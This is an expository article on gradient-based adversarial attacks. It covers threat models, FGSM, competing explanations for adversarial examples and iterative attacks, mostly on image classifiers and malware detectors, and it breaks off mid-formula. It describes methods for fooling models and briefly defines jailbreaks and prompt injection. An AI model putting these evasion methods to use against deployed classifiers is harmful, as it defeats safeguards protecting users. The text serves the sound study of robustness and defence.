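# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks, from Image Classifiers to Language Models

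## Adversarial examples and the use of gradients to find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known cases are photographs. Lecture notes from MIT show a picture of a pig that an image-recognition model labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech-recognition systems have the same weakness, and so do the language models behind chatbots, where the forbidden output is often an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.

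A gradient-based adversarial attack finds adversarial examples using the model's derivatives, the same kind of quantity that developers use to train it. Real attackers sometimes succeed without gradients. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that attackers evaded by cropping, masking or blurring images. Researchers use gradient attacks mainly to measure how well a model holds up in the worst case. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would have worked. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and that this bound may be useless if the attacks are weak.

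### Losses and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. For a grey-scale image, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights $\theta$, which are set during training. The softmax function then turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable class becomes the label.

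The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that could change. Training and attack both use the gradient of the loss, but with respect to different quantities. In training the images stay fixed, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the loss small over the whole collection of labelled examples:

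$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

An attack changes the image $x$ while keeping the model's weights fixed. The attacker needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is −1, the same brightening lowers the loss by about 0.01, so an attacker who wants a higher loss would darken the pixel instead. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradient describes the loss near $x$ and may point in a different direction a short distance away. Backpropagation, which computes the training gradient by working backwards from the output layer, also gives the input gradient with a similar amount of computation.

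### The attack as a constrained maximisation

Write $r$ for the change that the attacker adds to the image and $S$ for the set of permitted changes. The attack is then the problem

$$\max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x + r, y)$$

Without the restriction to $S$ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the gradient attacks then in use, whether they take one step or many, as different attempts to solve this maximisation. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks and flat stretches, so none of these methods is guaranteed to reach the true maximum, and the result depends on how well the attacker searches.

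The set $S$ usually contains all changes up to a certain size, and there is more than one way to measure size. For example, suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses (0.50, 0.20, 0.90). An attacker could add (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), which changes every pixel slightly, or (0.05, 0, 0), which changes one pixel more. The max norm is the largest change to any pixel, so it is 0.03 for the first change and 0.05 for the second. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 0.052 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A max-norm limit of 0.03 therefore permits only the first change, and a Euclidean limit of 0.05 permits only the second.

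The gap between the two measures widens with the size of the image. In a picture of 784 pixels, a change of 0.03 to every pixel has a max norm of 0.03 but a Euclidean norm of 0.84. The max-norm limit is usually called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). It is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result remains a valid image. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

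### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what they know and what counts as success. The set $S$ defines what they may change. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) add that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target, such as that an image classifier takes pixels as input and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on.

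A black-box attacker can still use gradients because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting examples to the target. Alternatively, the attacker can query the target repeatedly and estimate how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. According to NIST, recent query methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

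An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label $t$ and chooses $r$ to minimize $L(\theta, x + r, t)$, which pushes the network towards $t$. The result depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each attack, for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its goal. Including inputs that the model already gets wrong inflates the rate. On a classifier with 80% accuracy, an untargeted attack would be counted as successful on a fifth of the inputs without changing anything. The rate is also hard to interpret without the budget $\epsilon$, since a large enough $\epsilon$ will defeat almost any model. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change,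 and they warn that a classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may be less robust under attack. The most common defence in this literature is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them.

Most of this vocabulary carries over to text. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It represents each token by a learned list of numbers called an embedding, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user past the restrictions on a model's output. A prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text, such as a web page, to instructions from a more trusted party.

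### Evasion of spam and malware detectors

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter. Those filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. An attacker only had to disguise the words that counted most against the message, or insert words that counted in its favour.

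By 2013 many researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to resist attacks better than linear ones. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Against its nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the complexity of the classifier's internal transformation protected it. Biggio and Roli state that this hypothesis was wrong. The attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one did not show that a stronger attack would also fail.

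The stronger attack used the gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013 despite its later online posting, counted Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. It starts from a score $g(x)$ that is positive for files the classifier considers malicious and negative for files it considers legitimate. The attacker looks for the lowest score within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file $x^0$:

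$$\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The algorithm computes the gradient of $g$, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if it leaves. It repeats this until the score stops improving. The paper also considers inputs that can change only in whole units, where a gradient step usually produces an impossible input. In that case, the attack chooses a feasible neighbour that lowers the score and whose change lines up best with the gradient. Attacks on text used the same idea years later.

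In the PDF experiments, the attacker could only increase the counts of the roughly 100 keywords that the classifier used, because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. With the alarm threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. An attacker without access to the real model could train a substitute on 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and succeed only slightly less often.

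Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these experiments because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards regions dense with legitimate files, evasion became much more frequent. Researchers later used the term gradient masking for cases where adversarial examples exist but the input gradient misleads the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists vanishing gradients as one form of gradient masking.

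### Nearly invisible changes to images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the second discovery of 2013. The researchers wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, not to attack them. By Biggio and Roli's account, the team searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's label, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

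Their formulation reverses the one above. Instead of fixing a budget and making the error as large as possible, they fixed the error and made the change as small as possible:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $t$ the label the attacker wants, $m$ the number of pixel values and $\|r\|_2$ the Euclidean norm of the change. Biggio and Roli think this version is suitable for studying a network's sensitivity, but that a security test should set a fixed limit on the size of the change. A slight adjustment of the threshold can easily stop an input that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes, and a real attacker would go further if the limit allowed.

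An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(\theta, x + r, t)$$

with pixel values still between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the price of changing the image. If it is too high, the image stays close to the original and keeps its label. If it is too low, the label changes but the alteration is larger than necessary. They therefore solved the problem for one value of $c$, checked the label, adjusted $c$ and solved it again. For each solution they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and chooses its steps accordingly.

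The search found a convincing adversarial example for every image tested, on every network studied. In one test, it altered a random selection of correctly labelled photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, classified them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

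Random noise was far less damaging than adversarial changes. One small network classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly, but adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to a person, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, so testing a model with random disturbances is a poor way to predict its behaviour under attack.

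Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer by splitting the digit images into two halves and training separate networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half had a weak effect on a network of the same design trained on the second, raising its error rate from 2.1% on unaltered images to 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size gave 2.7%. The examples therefore did not depend entirely on one training run, although they were much less effective on a network trained on other data.

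Szegedy and colleagues then trained a small digit-recognition network on a constantly refreshed pool of these examples, and its error on ordinary test images was below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement was modest and the procedure was slow. Each example required a separate optimisation for each value of $c$, and each optimisation required many passes through the network. The weights also kept changing during training, so old examples became outdated and new ones had to be computed.

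Faster methods soon avoided much of this computation. *DeepFool* (2015) compared running times per image and found that its own search was substantially faster than L-BFGS and made smaller changes. In 2013, however, researchers had only L-BFGS. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that nobody had yet shown that adversarial training could improve on dropout on a leading benchmark, partly because generating examples with L-BFGS took too much computation for extensive experiments.

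## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the repeated optimisation of L-BFGS with a single formula. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. They derived the method from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models. FGSM became a standard tool, but researchers have disputed the theory since at least 2016.

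### The best attack on a linear model

The derivation starts with a model whose output is a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Suppose the attacker wants to raise this output and may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. A change $r$ adds $w_1r_1 + \dots + w_nr_n$ to the output. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the weight is positive the best choice is $r_i = \epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $r_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$. The best change and its effect are therefore

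$$r = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot r = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The budget limits the change to each input but not the number of inputs that change, so the effect can grow with $n$ while the max norm stays at $\epsilon$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has $n = 150{,}528$ values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the output shifts by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its output into the probability of one of two classes. An output of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%, and lowering that output by 10.5, to −5.5, reduces the probability to 0.4%.

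Now suppose every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each input value goes up or down by 0.007. Each term is then plus or minus 0.00007, and most terms cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is $0.00007 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.03. The random change has the same max norm and Euclidean norm as the adversarial one, but its effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 388. This explains why random noise was harmless in the earlier experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

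Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An ordinary digital image discards any difference finer than one brightness level, so changes smaller than that shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But they do affect a linear model's output if they all line up with its weights.

### From weights to the gradient of a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights that multiplies the input, but close to a given image its loss is roughly linear:

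$$L(\theta, x + r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \cdot r$$

Only the last term depends on $r$, and it has the same form as $w \cdot r$ with the input gradient in place of the weights. The same argument then gives FGSM:

$$r = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny entry moves as far as one with a large entry. It can do so because a max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, and changing one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under a Euclidean limit, the best linear step would be proportional to the gradient. Either version needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, with no constant to tune.

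For logistic regression FGSM is exact. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and output $w \cdot x + b$, the loss rises whenever $y(w \cdot x + b)$ falls, so the worst permitted change is always $-y\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. The loss after the attack is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i| - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)\Big)$$

A correct classification survives only if its margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is greater than $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

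### The experiments of 2014

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but confidently labelled it a gibbon after one FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.007$. This $\epsilon$ corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the coloured noise in the published figure is visible only because the figure amplifies it.

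Goodfellow and colleagues also ran FGSM on the whole test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They attacked softmax classifiers, which here are linear models with a softmax on top, and maxout networks, which are neural networks whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong labels |
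|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, so these changes are easy to see, unlike those to the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels in effect record only ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable.

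FGSM was cheap enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L\big(\theta, x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L), y\big)$$

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also helped on unaltered digits, where an enlarged network averaged 0.782% error over five training runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. When the network did misclassify an attacked image, its confidence was still high, at 81.4% on average.

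As controls, they trained networks with random noise of the same maximum size. The error under FGSM was still 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted exactly $\epsilon$ at random, and 90.4% when each change was drawn uniformly from between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. As the arithmetic above predicts, random changes barely move the output, so they give the network little to learn from. The 17.9% error, however, was measured against FGSM, the attack used in training, and attacks with more steps later defeated networks trained on FGSM examples.

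### The linearity explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers lie among the reals, and that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made this possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse. Their explanation rests on these premises:

1. Within a small budget around an ordinary input, a network's output changes almost linearly.
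2. Images have so many input values that tiny changes, all aligned with the gradient, add up to a large change in the output.
3. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one tends to fool others.

From the first two they concluded that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. The third accounts for transfer.

The argument that networks are nearly linear rests partly on how engineers build them. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, which makes training easier. Designers of older sigmoid networks also tuned them to stay mostly in the range where they respond almost linearly. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network's scores before the softmax followed nearly straight line segments and the network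 misclassified the digit over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear kind of model, gives high confidence only near stored reference points. FGSM produced a 55.4% error rate on a shallow RBF network, but the network's average confidence was only 1.2% on the attacked images it misclassified, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Deeper versions that resisted the attack were hard to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack.

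Goodfellow and colleagues tested the third premise by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to two other models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. The maxout network's mistakes therefore resembled those of a linear model, although Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of them.

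### Evidence on local linearity

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) described an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through, and applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. This contradicts the simplest form of the linear explanation, under which both ends would lie in the same region.

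Crossing regions matters because the gradient changes between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient along the path differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attack were more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. They concluded that their results falsify the core assumption of the linear explanation.

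Other evidence supports a weaker version of it. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whatever the training method. Penalising large gradients during training protected the networks about as well as training on attacked images, even against a multi-step attack. At this budget, the linear part of the loss accounted for most of the vulnerability.

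The two findings are compatible because much of the gradient can change along the path in directions unrelated to the attacker's step while the loss keeps rising along the step itself. The linear approximation at the original image then describes the network poorly but still gives the attacker a useful direction.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) analyzed networks with random weights, for inputs with $d$ values and a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, both the output and the length of the gradient are of order 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. A step of constant length, independent of $d$, therefore changes the sign of the output, and its length relative to the input shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The step follows the gradient itself,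 not its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the proof to networks with more layers. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, but the theorems don't cover trained networks, which are the kind Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

### Evidence on the number of dimensions

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the second premise. The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with $n$, but if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the original output $w \cdot x$ grows in proportion, so a larger image is no easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at each size. The change needed to fool 99% of test images had a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at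 the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. The images have 10,000 pixels and the classifier is linear, so linearity and high dimension aren't enough on their own to produce adversarial examples.

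Simon-Gabriel and colleagues revised the premise. Developers usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. If $m$ shrinks in this way, $\epsilon m n$ grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\epsilon n$. In the worked example, setting $m = 1/\sqrt{n}$ reduces the shift from 10.5 to 2.7, which is still large for an output of order 1. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and found that the gradients and the vulnerability of trained networks grew roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on $n$ and eventually removed it. Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks and their training. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers did not have this problem.

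Until recently there was little evidence from images with real detail at different resolutions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three collections, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool 90% of correctly classified images. From the smallest size to the largest, this measure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 in one collection of photographs and more than 20 in the AI-generated pictures. Under a strict $\sqrt{n}$ rule, it would fall by a factor of 39. Most of these networks had adversarial training, so the smaller effect fits the earlier finding that robust training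 weakens the dependence on size.

Higher resolution therefore makes real image classifiers easier to attack, but this doesn't explain why. Several theorems state that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions if each class of images spreads widely through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the classes in the image collections they studied occupy tiny volumes, so the theorems don't apply to them. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

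### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial examples to the tilt of a classifier's boundary. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the training images barely vary, it can lie very close to them and still separate them well. An attacker can then push an image across the boundary with a small step in that direction. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images.

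On this account, the strongest adversarial examples result from overfitting, and enough regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) should prevent them. Tanay and Griffin confirmed this for linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

The prediction has held only partly there. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a large weight penalty stopped their maxout network from learning the training set, while smaller penalties brought no benefit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had better results by penalising gradients, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell quickly while many successful attacks were still invisible to people. If the tilt were just overfitting, removing it should not reduce accuracy so much. Tanay and Griffin do allow for tilts that improve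 accuracy, which is close to the next explanation.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the small patterns attackers exploit are real evidence about the class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that improves accuracy, including faint ones that mean nothing to a person.

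They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{r \in S} y f(x + r)\Big] > 0$$

Features that meet the first condition but not the second are useful but non-robust. Training does not penalize a model for using them, and an attacker can reverse them within the budget.

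This implies that a network should be able to learn to recognise real objects from adversarial changes alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. When the new classes were chosen at random, a fresh network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data.

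A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that some visible evidence for the new class had leaked into the altered images. Every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would learn the wrong answers. The accuracy was still 43.7%, which is hard to explain if the changes only exploit an overfitted boundary.

Near-linearity in a high-dimensional space can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust classifier, even though the network's design and the number of pixels had not changed. The linear and feature-based explanations can still be combined. The faint features would explain which directions a network is sensitive to, and the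 addition of many small effects would explain why a tiny change along those directions is enough.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the feature account has limits. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no such features, and networks can't learn from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in general, and proposes testing whether a network can learn good representations from them alone.

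### Explanations since 2025

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and changing some of them disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition, so it remains open whether superposition causes vulnerability in full-sized networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this effect of adversarial training to the feature account, hypothesizing that non-robust features raise the loss under attack, so training discards them and fewer features have to share the network's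 dimensions.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a class had about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any image, so a short step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as predicted. This is a correlation, and training for robustness could produce both.

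None of these explanations is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism, and the 2026 studies add more explanations without ruling out the older ones.

### What FGSM requires

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence for linearity, but FGSM would also succeed under the rival explanations. If the boundary is tilted close to the data, a short step along the gradient will cross it. If the network relies on faint features, the gradient will point towards them. FGSM works as long as the loss at the end of the step is high enough to change the label, regardless of how the loss changes along the way.

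If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, no other attack could reach a higher loss than FGSM. An attack that succeeds where FGSM fails with the same $\epsilon$ is therefore evidence that the loss is curved.

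## Many gradient steps: iterative attacks and projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, so it can miss adversarial examples where the loss is curved. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The most widely used is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers also use to generate images for adversarial training. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the 2017 paper that made PGD standard, conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find much stronger adversarial examples. The evidence supports this for some networks, but PGD can fail on others that a different attack defeats easily.

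### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, and the attacker may change each by at most $\epsilon$. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the changes as fractions of $\epsilon$, so both must stay between −1 and 1. Let $g$ be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct class:

$$g(u_1, u_2) = -2 + 3u_1 + u_2 - 4u_1u_2$$

The classifier makes a mistake when $g$ is positive. The loss rises with $g$, so an attack can follow the gradient of $g$, which is $(3 - 4u_2,\ 1 - 4u_1)$.

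At the original input, $g = -2$ and the gradient is (3, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both inputs by the full budget and ends at (1, 1), where $g$ is again −2 and the attack fails. The step is too large because $g$ rises to −1 halfway along this diagonal and then falls.

An attack with steps half as large first moves to (0.5, 0.5), where $g = -1$. The gradient there is (1, −1). Its second entry has changed sign, so the next step raises the first input and lowers the second. This step ends at (1, 0), where $g = 1$ and the classifier makes a mistake.

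A third step would take the first input to 1.5, which is outside the budget, so the attack sets it back to 1. The step ends at (1, −0.5), where $g = 2.5$. A fourth step reaches (1, −1), where $g = 4$, the highest value within the budget.

### The basic iterative method

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this procedure for images as the basic iterative method:

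$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or left the valid brightness range, the clipping operation returns it to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level on a 256-level scale. For a budget of 16 levels they took 20 steps, enough for a pixel to change by the full 16 levels.

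They compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget to 32 levels had little further effect. The iterative method was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels.

Many ImageNet classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version, which aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability. At each step, it subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for that class from the image.

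The attacks that worked best on one network transferred worst to others. In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16 levels. The error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and 100% under the least-likely-class attack. They then gave the successful examples to a second Inception v3, trained from different random weights. It misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the basic iterative ones and only 13% of the least-likely-class ones. Iterative attacks may transfer worse because they overfit to the weights of one network. Wiyatno and colleagues note in their review that FGSM examples also survived printing and photographing best, and least-likely-class examples worst.

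### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reduced this trade-off by making each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their attack keeps a running total $v$, which starts at zero:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(v_{k+1})$$

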